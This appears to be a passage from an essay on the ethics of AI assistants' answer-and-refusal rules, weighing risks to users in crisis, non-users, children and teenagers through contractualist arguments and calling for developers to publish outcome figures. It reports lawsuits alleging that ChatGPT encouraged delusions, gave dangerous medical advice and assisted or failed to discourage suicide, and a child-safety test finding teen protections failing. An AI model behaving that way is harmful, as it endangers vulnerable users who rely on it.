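Developers can improve their models' replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that cut the replies falling short of its standards in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent. Because OpenAI measured replies, we can't tell from these figures how many lives the update saved.

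State governments allege serious harm. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They claim the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

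The complaints can't show whether ChatGPT does more good than harm, since people it has helped have no reason to sue. They are more relevant to what OpenAI told its users. If a company called its assistant safe while knowing it endangered people in crisis, the company couldn't claim that those people accepted the risk by using it. And if the company kept a rule it knew was bad for them when a better one was available, it couldn't defend itself by citing the rule's benefit to the average user.

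### People who never use the assistant

A question about a dose mainly endangers the person asking, but some questions endanger people who don't use the assistant at all. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. They want Claude to refuse to give real help with weapons that could kill many people, even when the person asking probably has a legitimate purpose, such as vaccine research.

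One dangerous person in a million can be enough to justify refusing a question. Suppose a million researchers and students ask about a virus, and one of them has a 1 percent chance of using the answer to kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, so answering would have to do a great deal of good for everyone else to outweigh the harm.

Spread over eight billion people, though, 1,000 deaths add only about 0.125 in a million to each person's risk of dying. A villager who doesn't own a phone gains from the rule if the answers speed up research on a vaccine that reaches her clinic and cuts her risk by more than that. If she has no clinic, she bears the risk and gets nothing, like the Amish under the flight paths. Compensation couldn't help her if the attack killed her.

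The developer can count only the benefits that would be lost if the assistant refused this one question. Anthropic hopes that AI will help defeat diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty, and benefits on that scale would certainly reach many non-users, but most of these benefits would still arrive after a refusal. The developer might keep nearly all of the rest by giving vetted laboratories access to a separate model.

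Contractualism protects the villager less than one might expect. On the ex ante view, a student whose project fails without the answer may have a stronger complaint than someone who faces an extra risk of 0.125 in a million. Reibetanz's version of the ex post view also discounts the deaths, because the attack will probably never happen. A contractualist who wants the assistant to refuse has to add something like Frick's principle about large losses of life. Someone who adds up expected deaths can conclude that the assistant should refuse without such a principle.

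People who don't use the assistant also benefit from many of its ordinary answers. When someone learns which cleaning products not to mix, everyone else in the house is safer. The person most likely to be harmed if someone misuses that answer often lives in the same house, which helps explain why answering can be a fair bet for them too.

### Children

Either a worried parent or an abuser may ask how abusers gain a child's trust. Answering helps a child with a watchful parent but can only harm a child whose own parent is the danger, and the developer can't find out who she is. The developer can still choose what the answer contains, and a list of warning signs with advice on what to do about them helps protective parents much more than it helps abusers. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to refuse anyone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others, and give the example of someone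 asking how to get unsupervised access to children.

Teenagers use assistants too, and a developer can often learn or estimate a user's age, so the group-by-group check requires separate figures for them. Suppose 3 percent of teenagers who ask the dose question are in crisis. For the rest, an answer lowers the risk by only 5 in a million, because an adult usually gives them their medicine. Compared with refusal, screening then changes the average teenager's risk by 0.97 × 0.95 × (−5) + 0.03 × 200 = +1.4 in a million. So even a teenager who doesn't know whether they will be in crisis does worse with screening than with refusal, although the average adult does better.

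So a stricter rule for teenagers could be justified alongside a looser one for adults. OpenAI already adds safeguards for users under 18 to its general rules. It clarified its principles on how assistants should relate to teenagers in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

A written rule protects teenagers only if the model follows it. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI can't easily justify the risk by saying that teenagers would have agreed to it, since many of them are still working out what they care about.

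### Principles that an AI could justify to each person

Some researchers want AI systems to follow principles that the people affected could accept. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't simply train an assistant to satisfy the preferences of its user, or of humanity as a whole. They propose that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on standards suited to the system's social role. For questions about doses, a pharmacist is a natural model, because pharmacists owe something to both the customer and the public.

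Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, come closer to the everyone-benefits standard. They describe a contract as an agreement that leaves each person better off, in expectation, than that person's best outside option. They also offer a way to choose between arrangements that meet this condition. If Δ*u*ᵢ is what person *i* gains compared with not cooperating, the ideal arrangement maximizes the product

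Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ.

Multiplying the gains favours an even division. Suppose two people could gain either 10 each, or 24 and 2. The second arrangement has the larger total, 26 against 20, but the first has the larger product, 100 against 48. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero.

The formula gives strange results if some people lose. Two losses multiplied together make a positive number, so an arrangement that harmed an even number of people, such as 10,000, could get a high score. The economists' version of the rule avoids this by considering only arrangements that leave nobody worse off. Compared with refusing everyone, neither answering everyone nor screening meets that condition. The partial answer might, if it also came with some help for people in crisis, so that they gained something too.

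An assistant could save computing by applying a stored rule to routine questions and simulating a negotiation only in harder cases. Levine and colleagues want it to pick the method with the highest expected product of the parties' gains, minus a penalty for the computing it uses. Extra thought is worthwhile when learning more about the people affected would improve the result by more than the added penalty.

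This is a sensible way to ration effort, but nobody actually consents in a simulated negotiation. The person in crisis hasn't taken part, and the villager doesn't know that anyone is negotiating for her. Levine and colleagues also see a place for real bargaining, such as citizens' assemblies, especially on new questions that affect many people. An assembly could include people who have lived through a suicidal crisis and people who never use AI. Its decision would carry more weight than the principles that participants in an experiment chose for an AI without knowing their own position.

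They accept that other aims could replace mutual benefit, including Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject. The choice of aim affects whether screening can be justified. Screening makes people in crisis worse off, so it can't be justified as a contract for mutual benefit, but an ex post contractualist could still think it justifiable to them because more people would die if the assistant refused everyone.

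### Which rules can pass, and what a developer would have to publish

A rule is most likely to pass when the answer protects people whatever their reason for asking, as with advice on what to do after swallowing too many tablets. A rule that has the assistant answer but leave out the dangerous details can also pass, if each group still gains something. Refusing to help with mass-casualty weapons can pass for ordinary users, who lose almost nothing and are safer. It may fail for the researcher who needed the answer, but a stronger complaint from the potential victims can justify the rule even if it doesn't benefit everyone.

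A rule of answering everyone fails the test when the answer endangers a recognisable group more than it helps them, however small the group. A rule also fails if only users benefit while non-users bear the risk. Screening fails for people in crisis over a single year, though it might pass over many years for those who recover.

To support any such claim, a developer would have to publish these figures for each important type of question:

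- the share of people asking who are in crisis, with separate figures for adults and teenagers
- how many of them the assistant misses, and how many other people it wrongly refuses
- what people do after a refusal, including how many find the same information elsewhere
- how each group's risk of death or serious injury changes, and what risk non-users bear
- the same results for the best alternative rule

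Developers have begun to measure how their models behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers tests on health questions, simulated conversations about mental health and replies to users under 18. Such tests could show how often models miss crises or wrongly refuse, but a rule may be bad even if a model follows it perfectly.

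Effects on deaths are much harder to measure. Suppose people in crisis have a yearly risk of death of 5,000 in a million, and an answer raises it to 6,000. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 86,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No ethics board would let researchers give dangerous information to a random half of the participants. A developer could instead introduce a safer rule in some regions before others, and let independent researchers compare deaths and hospital admissions between the regions. That would take years and require careful protection of people's privacy. Until someone does it, a developer can't show that its rule is good for people in crisis, though it can report how its assistant replies to them.
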